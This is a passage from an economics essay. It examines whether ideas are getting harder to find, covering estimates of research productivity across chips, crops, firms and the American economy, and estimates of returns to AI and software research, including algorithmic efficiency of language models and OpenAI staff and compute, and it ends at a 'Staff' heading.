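In 1985, each published clinical trial on cancer was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people, compared with just over one in 2006. However, publication counts are a poor measure of research effort because the publishing habits of scientists and journals also change.

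For both cancer measures, research productivity rose from 1975 until the mid-1980s before it fell, so research in a field can apparently get easier before it gets harder. Bui suggests that newer technologies, including AI, might still be in the rising phase, and asks whether the case studies are skewed toward mature fields.

Bloom and colleagues could study only technologies whose research input they could measure, so nobody knows how typical their cases are. In slides also titled *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2018) list other cases that they considered but dropped for lack of data, including the price of light, the efficiency of solar panels and the cost of reading a human genome. The price of light, for example, fell because of better generators as well as better bulbs, and they did not know how to add up all that research.

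### Firms

Case studies do not rule out that firms specialise ever more narrowly. If the number of firms that work on corn rises as fast as the number of corn researchers, each firm's research effort stays constant, and its research productivity might too. To check this, Bloom and colleagues used data since 1980 on companies listed on American stock exchanges. They measured research output by the growth of a firm's sales, stock market value, employment or sales per worker, averaged over each decade.

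Among the 469 firms with sales data covering three decades, research effort rose 3.8-fold and research productivity fell 9.2-fold, or 11.1% a year. Research productivity fell 4.5% a year when measured using sales per worker. It rose at about 12% of the firms and was roughly constant at fewer than 5%.

The firm data are weaker than the data for chips or crops because sales depend on competitors, advertising and the business cycle as well as on ideas. The main sample also includes only decades in which a firm grew, on the reasoning that innovation did not cause a shrinking firm's decline. When Bloom and colleagues instead treated every growth rate below 1% as 1%, the sample doubled and research productivity still fell by 10.3% a year. A harder problem is that young firms may grow quickly and then slow down for ordinary business reasons, which the calculation would count as falling research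 productivity.

The published article adds census data on manufacturers. According to Bui, research productivity in these data fell by 7.8% a year. It fell by 6.0% a year when the economists counted scientists directly instead of dividing spending by wages, so the decline doesn't come from the wage series.

### From falling productivity to β

Research productivity falls at a yearly rate of β · g_A when λ is 1, so β is the rate of the fall divided by the growth rate of technology. For chips:

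β = 7% / 35% = 0.2

and φ, which is 1 − β, is 0.8. Past discoveries helped chip researchers a great deal, but not quite enough to keep density growing at 35% a year with a constant staff.

For the American economy, research productivity fell by 5.1% a year. The figures in the online appendix imply that TFP grew by about 1.65% a year, so:

β = 5.1% / 1.65% = 3.1

This makes φ about −2.1, meaning that past discoveries made new ones harder to find. The 2017 draft gave 3.4, and the alternative wage adjustments in the appendix give 2.5 and 2.6.

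The next table gives β for each case where output can grow exponentially. It omits the medical cases, where β would depend on the units. The last column uses the faster wage growth from the online appendix.

| Case | Period | Yearly change in research productivity | β | φ if λ = 1 | β with faster wage growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American economy | 1930–2015 | −5.1% | 3.1 | −2.1 | 2.5 |
| Chip density (Moore's law) | 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
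| Corn, seed research | 1969–2009 | −9.9% | 7.2 | −6.2 | 6.4 |
| Corn, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | −6.2% | 4.5 | −3.5 | 3.8 |
| Soybeans, seed research | 1969–2009 | −7.3% | 6.3 | −5.3 | 5.5 |
| Soybeans, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | −4.4% | 3.8 | −2.8 | 2.9 |
| Cotton, seed research | 1969–2009 | −3.4% | 2.5 | −1.5 | 1.8 |
| Cotton, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | +1.3% | −0.9 | 1.9 | −1.7 |
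| Wheat, seed research | 1969–2009 | −6.1% | 6.8 | −5.8 | 5.7 |
| Wheat, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | −3.3% | 3.7 | −2.7 | 2.6 |
| Listed firms, sales | 3 decades | −11.1% | 1.1 | −0.1 | 1.0 |
| Listed firms, market value | 3 decades | −9.2% | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Listed firms, employment | 3 decades | −14.5% | 1.8 | −0.8 | 1.7 |
| Listed firms, sales per worker | 3 decades | −4.5% | 1.1 | −0.1 | 0.8 |

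Research productivity fell faster in chips than in the economy as a whole, even though β is about 15 times lower in chips, because chip density doubled far more often than TFP. Each doubling of density raised the research needed to keep up the pace by only about 15%, but density doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, which compounds to a roughly 18-fold increase. TFP growing at 1.65% a year takes 42 years to double once, and that one doubling raises the research needed almost ninefold.

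Chip density doubled so often because firms kept adding researchers. Bloom and colleagues suggest that they did so because of demand. Chips are useful in almost every industry, so more research was worth paying for even as each researcher achieved less. A fast fall in research productivity can therefore occur in a field with mild diminishing returns that attracts a lot of money, as well as in one that is running out of ideas.

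The rows are also not strictly comparable, because β depends on the scale used to measure technology. If engineers recorded how narrow a transistor is instead of how many fit in an area, the growth rate would be half as high and β would be 0.4. No natural scale exists for comparing transistors, bushels of corn and national income.

A critique on the blog Nintil argues that treating steady exponential growth as the benchmark is a choice, because some technologies improve faster than exponentially for a time and others improve by a constant amount each year. Bloom and colleagues concede most of this, and write that a more accurate title for their paper would be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" That is still the relevant question for forecasting doubling times.

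### Why β and λ are hard to separate

All the values of β above assume that λ is 1. Bloom and colleagues chose this value because dividing by wages already accounts for less talented recruits, duplication is probably worse in a sudden expansion than in a gradual one, and economists have not agreed on another value.

A lower λ implies a lower β. At a λ of 0.75, β is 0.15 for chips and, if TFP growth had been steady, about 2.3 for the economy. The returns to research, r = λ/β, remain about 5 for chips and 0.32 for the economy. The table therefore mostly provides estimates of r, since the separate values of β and φ depend on the assumed λ.

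Erdil and colleagues tried to estimate both parameters from the American data without fixing λ in advance. They put β at 5.42 (standard error 2.51) and λ at 1.33 (standard error 0.82). The 95% confidence intervals run from about 0.4 to 10.4 for β and from below zero to about 3 for λ. Their estimate of r, about 0.25, is much closer to the 0.32 that follows from Bloom and colleagues' β.

λ and β are hard to separate because research input and technology both rose steadily, with a correlation of 0.974. Each series leaves about 5% of the variation in the other unexplained (1 − 0.974²). Erdil and colleagues had 67 yearly data points, but for this purpose they were equivalent to only about three.

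Choosing a different measure of research input doesn't solve the problem either. Erdil and colleagues found that often no measure fits the data significantly better than assuming that λ is 0, meaning that research effort has no effect. They don't conclude that research is useless, because the data are too smooth and too few to show its effect.

Two meta-analyses by Neves and Sequeira, cited by Erdil and colleagues, combine independent estimates of the idea production function. The first found weakly diminishing returns to the stock of ideas, which suggests a φ not far below 1. The second found fairly strong diminishing returns to research input, which suggests a λ well below 1. Values like these can fit the same growth record as a β of 3.1. For example, if λ were 0.25, an r of 0.32 would need a β of only about 0.8. But many of the studies measure ideas by counting patents, so their φ is not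 on the same scale as the φ for TFP.

If research input stays constant, each doubling takes 2^β times as long as the last. That is 1.7 times as long at a β of 0.8, and 8.6 times at 3.1. The historical record of the American economy fits both values, which matters for any forecast of what happens when research slows.

### The Schumpeterian alternative

The main rival to Jones's theory is Schumpeterian growth theory, which keeps φ at 1 for each product and spreads research over a growing number of products. It is named after Joseph Schumpeter, who described growth as new products displacing old ones. In this theory, long-run growth depends on the share of its resources that a society spends on research, so a country that keeps spending the same share of its income on research can keep growing at the same rate forever, even if its population stops growing.

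Ha and Howitt (2006), in *Accounting for Trends in Productivity and R&D*, compared the two theories with American data from the second half of the 20th century. Their main evidence concerns the growth rate of research labour, which fell more than threefold after 1953. If Jones is right, the growth of technology should have fallen too. In the notation used here, his model implies that the growth rate of technology changes at a proportional rate of:

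β · (r · g_I − g_A)

In semi-endogenous theory, a fall in g_I lowers the long-run growth rate of technology, but TFP growth showed no dramatic decline. American research spending stayed between 2.1% and 2.9% of GDP from 1957 to 2000, and a roughly constant share is the condition for steady growth in Schumpeterian theory.

Ha and Howitt also ran two statistical tests. The first looked for cointegration, in which two series drift over time but some fixed combination of them stays stable. Jones's theory predicts this link between technology and research input, but they found no sign of it. They did find strong evidence for the stable link between research spending and GDP that Schumpeterian theory predicts. In the second, they used each theory to forecast TFP growth beyond the years used to fit it. Jones's theory did much worse because it kept predicting a slowdown that didn't happen.

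The stable share of research in GDP is consistent with Jones's model, which also has a constant share in balanced growth. The missing slowdown is harder to reconcile with the model, particularly if β is as high as 3.1. The formula above implies that with a β of 3, growth in technology takes only about 14 years to fall halfway from 2% to 1%, so the effect of a threefold fall in the growth of research labour should have been visible well before 2000. With a low β, the adjustment can take a century or more, and the slowdown could easily not show up in half a century of data. Ha and Howitt's evidence could therefore mean either that Jones is wrong or that he is right and β is much lower than Bloom and colleagues estimate.

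According to the 2018 slides, TFP growth in American private business fell from 1.2% a year in 1990–2003 to 0.7% in 2003–2015. Growth in research employment also fell over roughly the same period, from 3.2% to 2.1% a year in the United States and from 3.3% to 0.5% in Japan. This fits Jones's theory, and Bloom and colleagues suggest that slower growth in research may have contributed to the productivity slowdown. But this is only one episode, and it coincided with a financial crisis.

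Other studies are split. Ha and Howitt cite Ulku's estimate, based on 41 countries from 1981 to 1997, that φ is almost exactly 1, the Schumpeterian value. But Dierk Herzer's results favour semi-endogenous growth.

The best evidence against the Schumpeterian theory comes from individual technologies such as corn, where research effort multiplied but progress did not speed up. Defenders of the theory could reply that corn is now many products, with ever more varieties for different soils and climates, so research on each variety has not grown. Bloom and colleagues list this among the ways they could be wrong.

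They also acknowledge another possible exception, in which research on improving existing products faces diminishing returns but research that creates new kinds of product does not. This could be true if the number of people creating new kinds of product has stayed constant. They think this unlikely, because no existing growth model explains why that number would stay constant as the population grows. Even if it were true, it would not help someone forecasting a single technology, because inventing new kinds of product does not remove the diminishing returns to improving an existing one.

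### Ideas or the growth drawn from them

Bloom and colleagues measure ideas by the growth that follows them. If something else holds back growth, such as weaker competition, it appears in their results as a fall in research productivity. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) matched American patents to census records of private firms from 1977 to 2021 to test separately whether research still produces patents and whether patents still produce growth.

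Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research rose between 1977 and 2017. Citations from other firms also rose per dollar, as did breakthrough patents, meaning those that differ from earlier patents and resemble later ones. Among listed companies, the simple count of patents per dollar fell, which may be why earlier researchers saw a decline. Listed companies' share of patents fell from 63% to 55% over the period, so a study of them alone misses a growing share of innovation.

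They also estimated that 10% more research spending by a firm was associated with about 2.6% more patents in the late 1970s and about 4.8% more by the 2010s. These figures are close to a λ for individual firms, although they are not causal estimates, and they are well below 1 in every period. In the second step, firms whose stock of patents grew faster also increased their sales per worker faster, and this link was at least as strong at the end as at the start. Growth unrelated to a firm's own patents declined, especially after 2002.

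Fort and colleagues conclude that ideas are not getting harder to find. Whether this contradicts Jones depends on what a patent measures. If each patent adds a fixed amount to the level of technology, then a year's patents are dA/dt, and patents per unit of research equal θ · A^φ when λ is 1. A rise in this ratio means that φ is above 0, which conflicts with the estimate of −2.1 for the American economy but is consistent with a β between 0 and 1. If instead each patent improves technology by a fixed percentage, as Bloom and colleagues assume for an idea, the rise contradicts any β above 0.

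The evidence on growth somewhat favours the first reading, because Fort and colleagues relate a firm's growth to the percentage increase in its stock of patents. On that reading, a firm needs ever more new patents each year to keep growing at the same rate.

Fort and colleagues also caution that patents are limited evidence. Firms keep many inventions secret, and the unpatented ideas could be the ones that matter most and are getting scarcer. The unexplained fall in growth could also come from weaker spillovers, if each firm now gains less from other firms' discoveries. That would suggest that ideas have become less valuable, even if they are no harder to find. Fort and colleagues cite another explanation from Ekerdt and Wu, in which average research productivity falls while firms move less suitable workers from production into research, and stops falling once that shift ends.

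The Asterisk magazine essay *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* draws the firmer conclusion that markets have become worse at turning new technology into productivity. It argues that innovative firms find it harder to commercialise their inventions and win market share, so good ideas have less effect on the economy.

If that is right, the β of 3.1 for the American economy is too high as a description of research, because it includes the effect of poorly working markets. The β of 0.2 for chips is less affected, because transistor density is an engineering measurement that weak competition between retailers, for example, can't lower. Fort and colleagues also object that Bloom and colleagues can fit any record by choosing a new β for each sector and period. Different values across sectors are not a serious problem, since corn and chips need not be equally hard to improve. A β that drifts over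 time within one technology would be more serious, because forecasts rely on the past value continuing to hold.

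## Estimates from software and from AI research

Two growth rates are enough for a rough estimate of r, the returns to research: that of the technology and that of the research behind it. For AI, neither is well known. Companies rarely disclose how much compute they used to train a model, and the measured growth of algorithmic efficiency depends on what counts as an improvement. The usual figures give an r close to 1 for AI research, but other defensible figures give values from about 0.4 to 2.6.

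### How fast algorithmic efficiency has grown

Most later work starts from a growth rate of about threefold a year. It comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, who collected results for 231 language models published between 2012 and 2023. Each result shows how well a model predicts text from Wikipedia or from the Penn Treebank, an older collection of English. Prediction error falls in a regular way as developers enlarge the model and its training text, and researchers call this regularity a scaling law:

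error = a / N^p + b / D^q

Here N is the number of parameters (a model's adjustable numbers), D is the amount of training text, and a, b, p and q are constants. Ho and colleagues assumed that better methods act like extra parameters and extra text, and that both effects grow at constant yearly rates. Training compute is roughly proportional to N times D, so the two rates add up to the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency. Their preferred version gave a doubling time of 8.4 months (95% confidence interval roughly 5 to 14 months), or about 2.7-fold growth a year.

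The method assumes steady exponential growth, so it cannot show whether progress was slowing down. A slowdown during a period of known research input would help to estimate β, the difficulty parameter. The method also assumes that all laboratories have equally good algorithms and data at any given time. Anson Ho conceded in a 2026 essay for Epoch AI that this is false. He cited an analysis by Parker Whitfill, according to which the error could bias the result in either direction and the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower than estimated.

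The simpler alternative is to measure how fast the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls across successive models. This needs few assumptions, but usually only a handful of models qualify. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives an example in which OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, the compute requirement would fall 244-million-fold in a year. Ho reports that the study's main estimate was a sixfold improvement a year, and that direct comparisons gave about tenfold, with individual results between twofold and 400-fold.

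Other estimates fall above and below threefold a year. Cunningham and colleagues report Whitfill and colleagues' estimate as 3.5-fold a year, while Ho's essay lists it as threefold, with a range of 2 to 40. Cunningham and colleagues also mention, in a footnote without a source, that the compute needed to match GPT-2 fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, which works out to 2.6-fold a year. Ho also lists an estimate by Aaron Scher of about 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

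Ho's own best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. It is higher than his 2024 figure partly because the 2024 study covered only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. The new estimate also covers post-training, in which developers teach the model to follow instructions and reason through problems. Ho cites an estimate that the first reasoning models gained as much on some benchmarks as they would have from ten times the training compute, but this was a one-time gain, not a yearly rate. Companies publish too little about post-training compute for anyone to fit a trend to it.

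Agreement between estimates can also mislead when they measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three well-known figures for language models, with halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months. Two describe the compute needed to train a model, and only these measure algorithmic efficiency as this analysis defines it. The third describes the cost of running a model, which falls largely because developers train small models on the outputs of larger ones (distillation).

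Ho himself found tenfold annual growth in efficiency hard to reconcile with the models. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient. Their designs differ in many details, but the two are recognisably the same kind of system. He suggests that some improvements may help more at larger scale, and that much of the progress may come from better data.

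### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to estimate the historical gain from its parts. They trained small language models, swapped one component at a time for its older version, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same error. Most changes reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the changes together, including the move from the older LSTM design to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7. They then added published estimates for changes they could not test, such as better data and better ways of splitting text into units, but the total was still below 100, compared with Ho and colleagues' estimate of 22,000.

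Gundlach and colleagues explain most of the gap by scale. When they trained LSTMs and Transformers of several sizes, the Transformer's advantage grew with the difficulty of the target. At one error level it needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute, and at a lower error level it needed 1/29. Extending both lines to the compute of a large 2023 model gives a 352-fold advantage. A second change, in how developers divide compute between model size and training text, adds a factor of 3.7 at that scale. Changes that help equally at every scale add only 2.6. The product is about 3,360, which over 2012–2023 amounts to 2.1-fold growth a year, and the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. (Cunningham and colleagues quote somewhat different rates from the same study, 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the largest.)

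The extrapolation is long, since the largest LSTM runs used less than 10^17 arithmetic operations and the 2023 models used about 10^22. The 352-fold figure depends heavily on the measured slopes of the two lines, and nobody has trained a giant LSTM to check it. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports a similar contrast. Josephson's group at the University of Chicago got a 3.5-fold gain from three changes to a small model, whereas published estimates for the Transformer at large scale range from 10-fold to 50-fold. This is only partial support, since the group took the large-scale figures from the literature.

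If the result holds, algorithmic efficiency has no single growth rate. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of Transformers with the same modern design, each trained with more compute than the last. Compared with LSTMs, the series gains 63% in efficiency a year. Compared with a slightly older Transformer, it is always twice as efficient, so its annual gain is zero. Both measurements are correct, although the example includes no new discoveries during those years.

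The consequence for Jones's model is easy to work out. Gundlach and colleagues put the yearly growth in the compute of notable models at 4.1-fold. An efficiency gain of 63% a year from scale alone then means that each 1% of extra training compute raises measured efficiency by about 0.35%:

ln 1.63 / ln 4.1 = 0.49 / 1.41 = 0.35

On that measure, 0.49 of the yearly logarithmic growth in algorithmic efficiency comes from larger training runs and the rest from new research. In the idea production function, all of this growth comes from research. The distinction matters most when budgets stop growing. In Jones's model, progress slows gradually when research effort is constant, whereas gains from scaling up old ideas stop as soon as training runs stop growing.

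Researchers may also need large training runs to discover new ideas. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 innovations in the pretraining of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the compute used to develop each. Half of them would still have been possible if developing an innovation could use no more compute than training GPT-2 did. Among the innovations that used significant resources, however, compute requirements doubled every year. Counting innovations also gives a small tweak the same weight as the Transformer. If a few scale-dependent ideas produced most of the gain, as Gundlach and colleagues argue, the half above the GPT-2 limit could matter far more than the half below it. Some such ideas look unremarkable in small tests, and a laboratory without large computers might discard them.

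### Better data

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the other explanation. They trained small models on combinations of published model-building recipes and public text collections, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. They scored the models on ten fairly easy question sets, because errors on different collections of text are not comparable. At their largest budget, 10^19 operations, newer data cut the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, and newer recipes cut it 3.7-fold.

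The 2025 data and the 2025 recipe together improved efficiency by 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. Multiplying their separate gains would give 44-fold. In the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, too, the combined gain was smaller than the product of the separate gains.

A rate of 1.57 is far below threefold, and Patel and Han expect that it misses substantial gains. Their models are too small to show gains that appear only at scale, and they left out human-written specialist data and synthetic data (text generated by other models). The estimate could also be too high for large models, because careful text selection probably helps small models most. Large models have room to learn from mediocre text as well. The experiment is good evidence that data mattered, but weaker evidence of how much it mattered for the largest models.

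Ho gives further reasons to take data seriously. Companies spend billions of dollars on it, and he notes that one supplier, Surge AI, had revenue of more than $1 billion. Better data also makes it easier to explain why models kept improving in a year when training compute grew little. Distillation can make gains in algorithmic efficiency look very large. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the abilities of a larger model called BERT while using about 3% of the training compute. That figure leaves out the compute used to train BERT, which DistilBERT depended on. Estimates of algorithmic efficiency that include distilled models are therefore too high for anyone working at the frontier.

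If data drives much of the progress, measures of research input should include spending on data as well as on staff and computers. If spending on data grew faster than the rest, r is lower than the usual estimates. Data may also be a purer case of fishing out than algorithms are. Most of the collections that Patel and Han compared are selections from the same web archive, Common Crawl, and developers can filter a fixed archive only so far. Synthetic data might remove that limit, but Patel and Han did not test it.

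### A chess engine and four other kinds of software

Outside AI, the open-source chess engine Stockfish has an unusually complete record of both research and results. Its developers test proposed changes on a shared platform, Fishtest. Erdil and colleagues used the number of tests completed per day as research input. They measured the level of technology by converting Stockfish's Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength, into computing speed. A gain of 99 points improves play about as much as running the old version on a computer twice as fast.

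The study fitted a version of the idea production function to 255 measurements of the strength of the chess engine Stockfish between 2013 and 2024. The model includes random variation in how much each test yields and allows for sudden jumps, such as the one in 2020, when the developers added a small neural network to evaluate positions.

| Parameter | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| β | 0.48 | 0.07 |
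| λ | 0.39 | 0.08 |
| r = λ/β | 0.83 | 0.15 |

Research input to Stockfish rose unevenly, unlike research input to the American economy, so the data can separate β from λ. The standard error of r is large enough that the estimate is easily consistent with r = 1.

Dividing the growth rates gives a very different answer. Efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%, for a ratio of 2.4, which is almost three times the fitted value. The ratio equals r only in balanced growth, and Stockfish was far from it. The idea production function gives the general relation:

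r = g_A / g_I + h / (β · g_I)

Here h is the proportional change per year in the growth rate g_A. If progress is slowing, h is negative and the simple ratio is too high. The fitted parameters imply that Stockfish's growth rate was falling by about 17% a year at its average pace, which lowers the ratio from 2.4 to about 0.8. The growth rate would have settled slowly, because with λ · g_I at 9% a year, the gap between the doubling time and its long-run value takes nearly eight years to halve.

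The evidence that testing drives progress is statistically significant (p = 0.004), but Erdil and colleagues call it weaker than they would like. Fitted to the first 80% of the record, the model with a research input predicted the remaining 20% only slightly better than a model without one. Progress may also affect testing. Volunteers might run more tests when promising changes are waiting, which could make λ look larger than it is, or when progress stalls, which would have the opposite effect. Erdil and colleagues looked for a variable that would separate the effect of testing on progress from the reverse, but found none.

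They had only an average rate of progress over a period for four other fields: computer vision, reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding good outcomes), linear programming (finding the best allocation under simple constraints), and SAT solvers (programs that look for values that make a logical formula true). One growth rate cannot determine three parameters, so they used Bayesian inference, which starts from a range of plausible values and narrows it with the data. The starting range for r was wide, with 90% of the probability between 0.03 and 37.5. They measured research input by the number of different authors who published on the subject.

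| Field | Period | Doubling time of efficiency | Median r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| SAT solvers | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |

All four medians are above 1, and three of the four intervals include 1. The medians are close to what simple division gives (1.45, 1.66, 4.17 and 1.51, in the same order), as expected from a single growth rate, so they could be wrong in the same way as the ratio for Stockfish. The SAT figure has especially little evidence behind it, because its two-year doubling time comes from combining the usual two-year doubling of Moore's law with a finding that better algorithms had at least as much impact as better hardware. The data provide almost no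 information for estimating β and λ separately. For computer vision, the interval for β runs from 0.2 to 4.1 and the one for λ from 0.3 to 6.0.

### Estimates for AI from paper and author counts

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson built on these results in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They asked whether r exceeds 1, the critical value if AI systems ever do all the research. They define r as the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, which in balanced growth matches the definition used here.

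Eth and Davidson also look at algorithms of every kind. Among those that handle large problems, the median improved by 28% a year. Employment in American programming jobs and the number of computer science degrees both grew by around 7% a year between 1970 and 2014. Dividing 28% by 7% gives a ratio of 4, which they advise treating with great caution. Most programmers don't invent algorithms, and the number who do may have grown at a different rate.

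Their overall guess for AI is between 1 and 4. They reach the upper end by raising the vision estimate by up to a factor of two for improvements made after training, such as better prompting and tools, and by perhaps another factor of two for new abilities that efficiency measures miss. They lower the range to between 0.5 and 2 for a world in which the amount of computer hardware stops growing, because experiments need compute and, in the past, each increase in hardware let researchers look for algorithms suited to a new scale. These adjustments are judgements rather than measurements, and the two upward ones could count the same gains twice where post-training improvements also appear as new abilities. Gundlach and colleagues later provided some experimental support for the reduction for fixed hardware.

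In 2025, Ho and Whitfill used the same Bayesian method to estimate r for language models, using the number of papers published each year on both natural language processing and deep learning. They found a median of 1.89, with a 90% interval from 1.07 to 3.21. For computer vision they found 1.26, with an interval from 0.73 to 2.09. That is lower than the 1.44 Erdil and colleagues found, but well within the uncertainty of both estimates.

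Language models are the only AI field here whose whole interval lies above 1, but the interval reflects only statistical uncertainty given the data, not the possibility that paper counts are the wrong input. A count of language papers misses ideas from other fields, such as residual connections, a way of passing signals through deep networks that came from computer vision. It also includes academic papers that had no effect on any model, and it doesn't directly measure the compute that researchers used. If laboratories publish less than they used to, the count would grow more slowly than their research, which would make the estimate of r too high.

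### Staff and compute at OpenAI

Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a second approach, which measures the inputs of one laboratory. They treat research input as a combination of staff and compute, and use figures for OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. The logarithmic growth rates are:

- 1.3 a year for compute (3.7-fold), from data on OpenAI's yearly spending on computing power
- 0.85 a year for staff (2.3-fold), from its headcount
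- 1.1 a year for algorithmic efficiency (threefold), from estimates for language models

To combine compute and staff, they need the elasticity of research input with respect to each. Economists infer it from spending. A company that buys its inputs as cheaply as possible keeps adding compute until the last dollar on compute achieves as much as the last dollar on salaries, and at that point each input's share of spending equals its elasticity. Ho and Whitfill guess that compute takes between 59% and 75% of research spending, and use 0.67. The calculation is then:

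g_I = 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 = 1.15

r = 1.1 / 1.15 = 0.96

The result barely depends on the share of compute, since the two inputs grew at similar rates. A share of 0.59 gives an r of 0.99, and a share of 0.75 gives 0.93. Tadepalli and Cunningham and colleagues also arrive at values near 1 in 2026. (Ho and Whitfill go on to lower their estimates for the case where AI systems supply more labour but compute stays fixed.)

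The other parts of the estimate matter much more. OpenAI also uses research from universities and other companies, and academic research has probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's own staff and computers. If so, a measure of input that included outside research would grow more slowly, and r would be higher. For illustration, suppose that half of the research behind OpenAI's progress came from outside and grew at 0.3 a year, an invented figure. Total input would then grow at 0.73 a year and r would be 1.5. The size of this correction depends on how useful outside ideas are for the largest models. If most of them work only on small models, counting only OpenAI's staff and computers is nearly right.

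The growth rate of algorithmic efficiency has an even larger effect, because r is proportional to it. The next table holds research input growth at 1.15 a year and varies only the efficiency estimate.

| Estimate of algorithmic efficiency | Growth per year | Logarithmic rate | Implied r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, small models | 1.57-fold | 0.45 | 0.4 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2023 scale | 2.1-fold | 0.74 | 0.6 |
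| Compute needed to match GPT-2 | 2.6-fold | 0.94 | 0.8 |
| Ho and colleagues, rounded | 3-fold | 1.10 | 1.0 |
| Whitfill and colleagues, as Cunningham and colleagues quote it | 3.5-fold | 1.25 | 1.1 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main estimate | 6-fold | 1.79 | 1.6 |
| Ho's best guess for all training | 10-fold | 2.30 | 2.0 |
| Scher's guess | 20-fold | 3.00 | 2.6 |

Some of these rows combine an efficiency rate from one period with inputs from another, so they illustrate how sensitive r is and are not separate estimates. Ho writes in his essay that moving from threefold to tenfold growth should raise r "several-fold". In this calculation r roughly doubles, because it depends on the logarithm of the yearly multiple. His 80% interval for efficiency, from 2-fold to 50-fold, gives an r between 0.6 and 3.4.

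Some of the threefold growth may also have come from larger training runs rather than research. If larger runs account for 0.49 of the 1.1, as the LSTM comparison suggests, then research accounts for only 0.61 and r falls to about 0.5. This correction relies on the long extrapolation described earlier, and it would lower r by less if total growth were higher. Ho thinks the corrections for faster growth and for scale work in opposite directions, with an unclear net effect, though after his review he considered an explosion driven by software alone less likely than he had before.

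The ratio also assumes balanced growth. Ho and Whitfill assume that software progresses at a constant rate, but they say that the evidence for this is weak and that reasoning models may have sped up progress. If efficiency growth was accelerating, h in the earlier formula is positive and the true r is higher than the ratio. If it was slowing while inputs kept growing, the true r is lower, as it was for Stockfish. A yearly series for algorithmic efficiency would show whether growth was accelerating or slowing, but Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate.

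Headcount is also an imperfect measure because, as Cunningham and colleagues point out, it includes everyone a company employs, whereas the model's labour input should count only researchers. If OpenAI hired salespeople faster than researchers after ChatGPT became popular, its research labour grew more slowly than 0.85 a year and r is a little higher. If research labour grew at half that rate, g_I would fall to 1.01 and r would rise to only 1.1.

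### What an r near 1 implies for φ

The next table gathers the estimates of r for software and AI.

| Subject | Research input | Method | r | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, 2013–2024 | Tests per day | Fitted to 255 measurements | 0.83 | Standard error 0.15 |
| Computer vision | Authors | Bayesian, one growth rate | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Computer vision | Papers | Bayesian, one growth rate | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
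| Reinforcement learning | Authors | Bayesian, one growth rate | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| SAT solvers | Authors | Bayesian, one growth rate | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming | Authors | Bayesian, one growth rate | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |
| Language models | Papers | Bayesian, one growth rate | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Language models, OpenAI inputs | Staff and compute | Ratio of growth rates | 0.96 | 0.6–3.4 with Ho's interval for efficiency |
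| AI software, Eth and Davidson | Mixed | Judgement | 1–4 | 0.5–2 if hardware stays fixed |

An r of 1 lies between the value of about 5 for computer chips and the 0.32 for the American economy. What it implies for φ depends on λ:

φ = 1 − λ / r

| λ | φ if r = 0.5 | φ if r = 1 | φ if r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 0.75 | −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 0.5 |

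If r is 1, φ is 1 − λ, so φ is 0 when λ is 1. If researchers duplicate much of each other's work and λ is 0.25, φ is 0.75, close to the 0.8 for computer chips. Fishing out would dominate only if r is below λ, which happens in the table only when r is 0.5 and λ is above 0.5. In every cell φ is below 1, as Jones's theory requires.

Forecasts still need separate values for β and λ, and Stockfish is the only case here where the data estimate both with any precision. If AI research had Stockfish's λ of 0.39 and an r of 1, β would be 0.39 and φ would be 0.61. But the Stockfish study measures input by counting automated tests, which resemble experimental compute more than staff, and these tests are nearly identical and take little compute. Researchers at an AI company would have a higher λ if they avoided some duplication by choosing different problems, and a lower one if they had to wait for the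 same scarce computers.

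## How fast AI research inputs are growing, and a forecast based on compute

An estimate of r gives the progress that each doubling of research input produces, but a forecast also needs to include how fast that input doubles. Frontier laboratories, the companies that train the most capable models, are adding staff, computing power and AI agents at very different rates, and some of this growth cannot last long.

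### Staff

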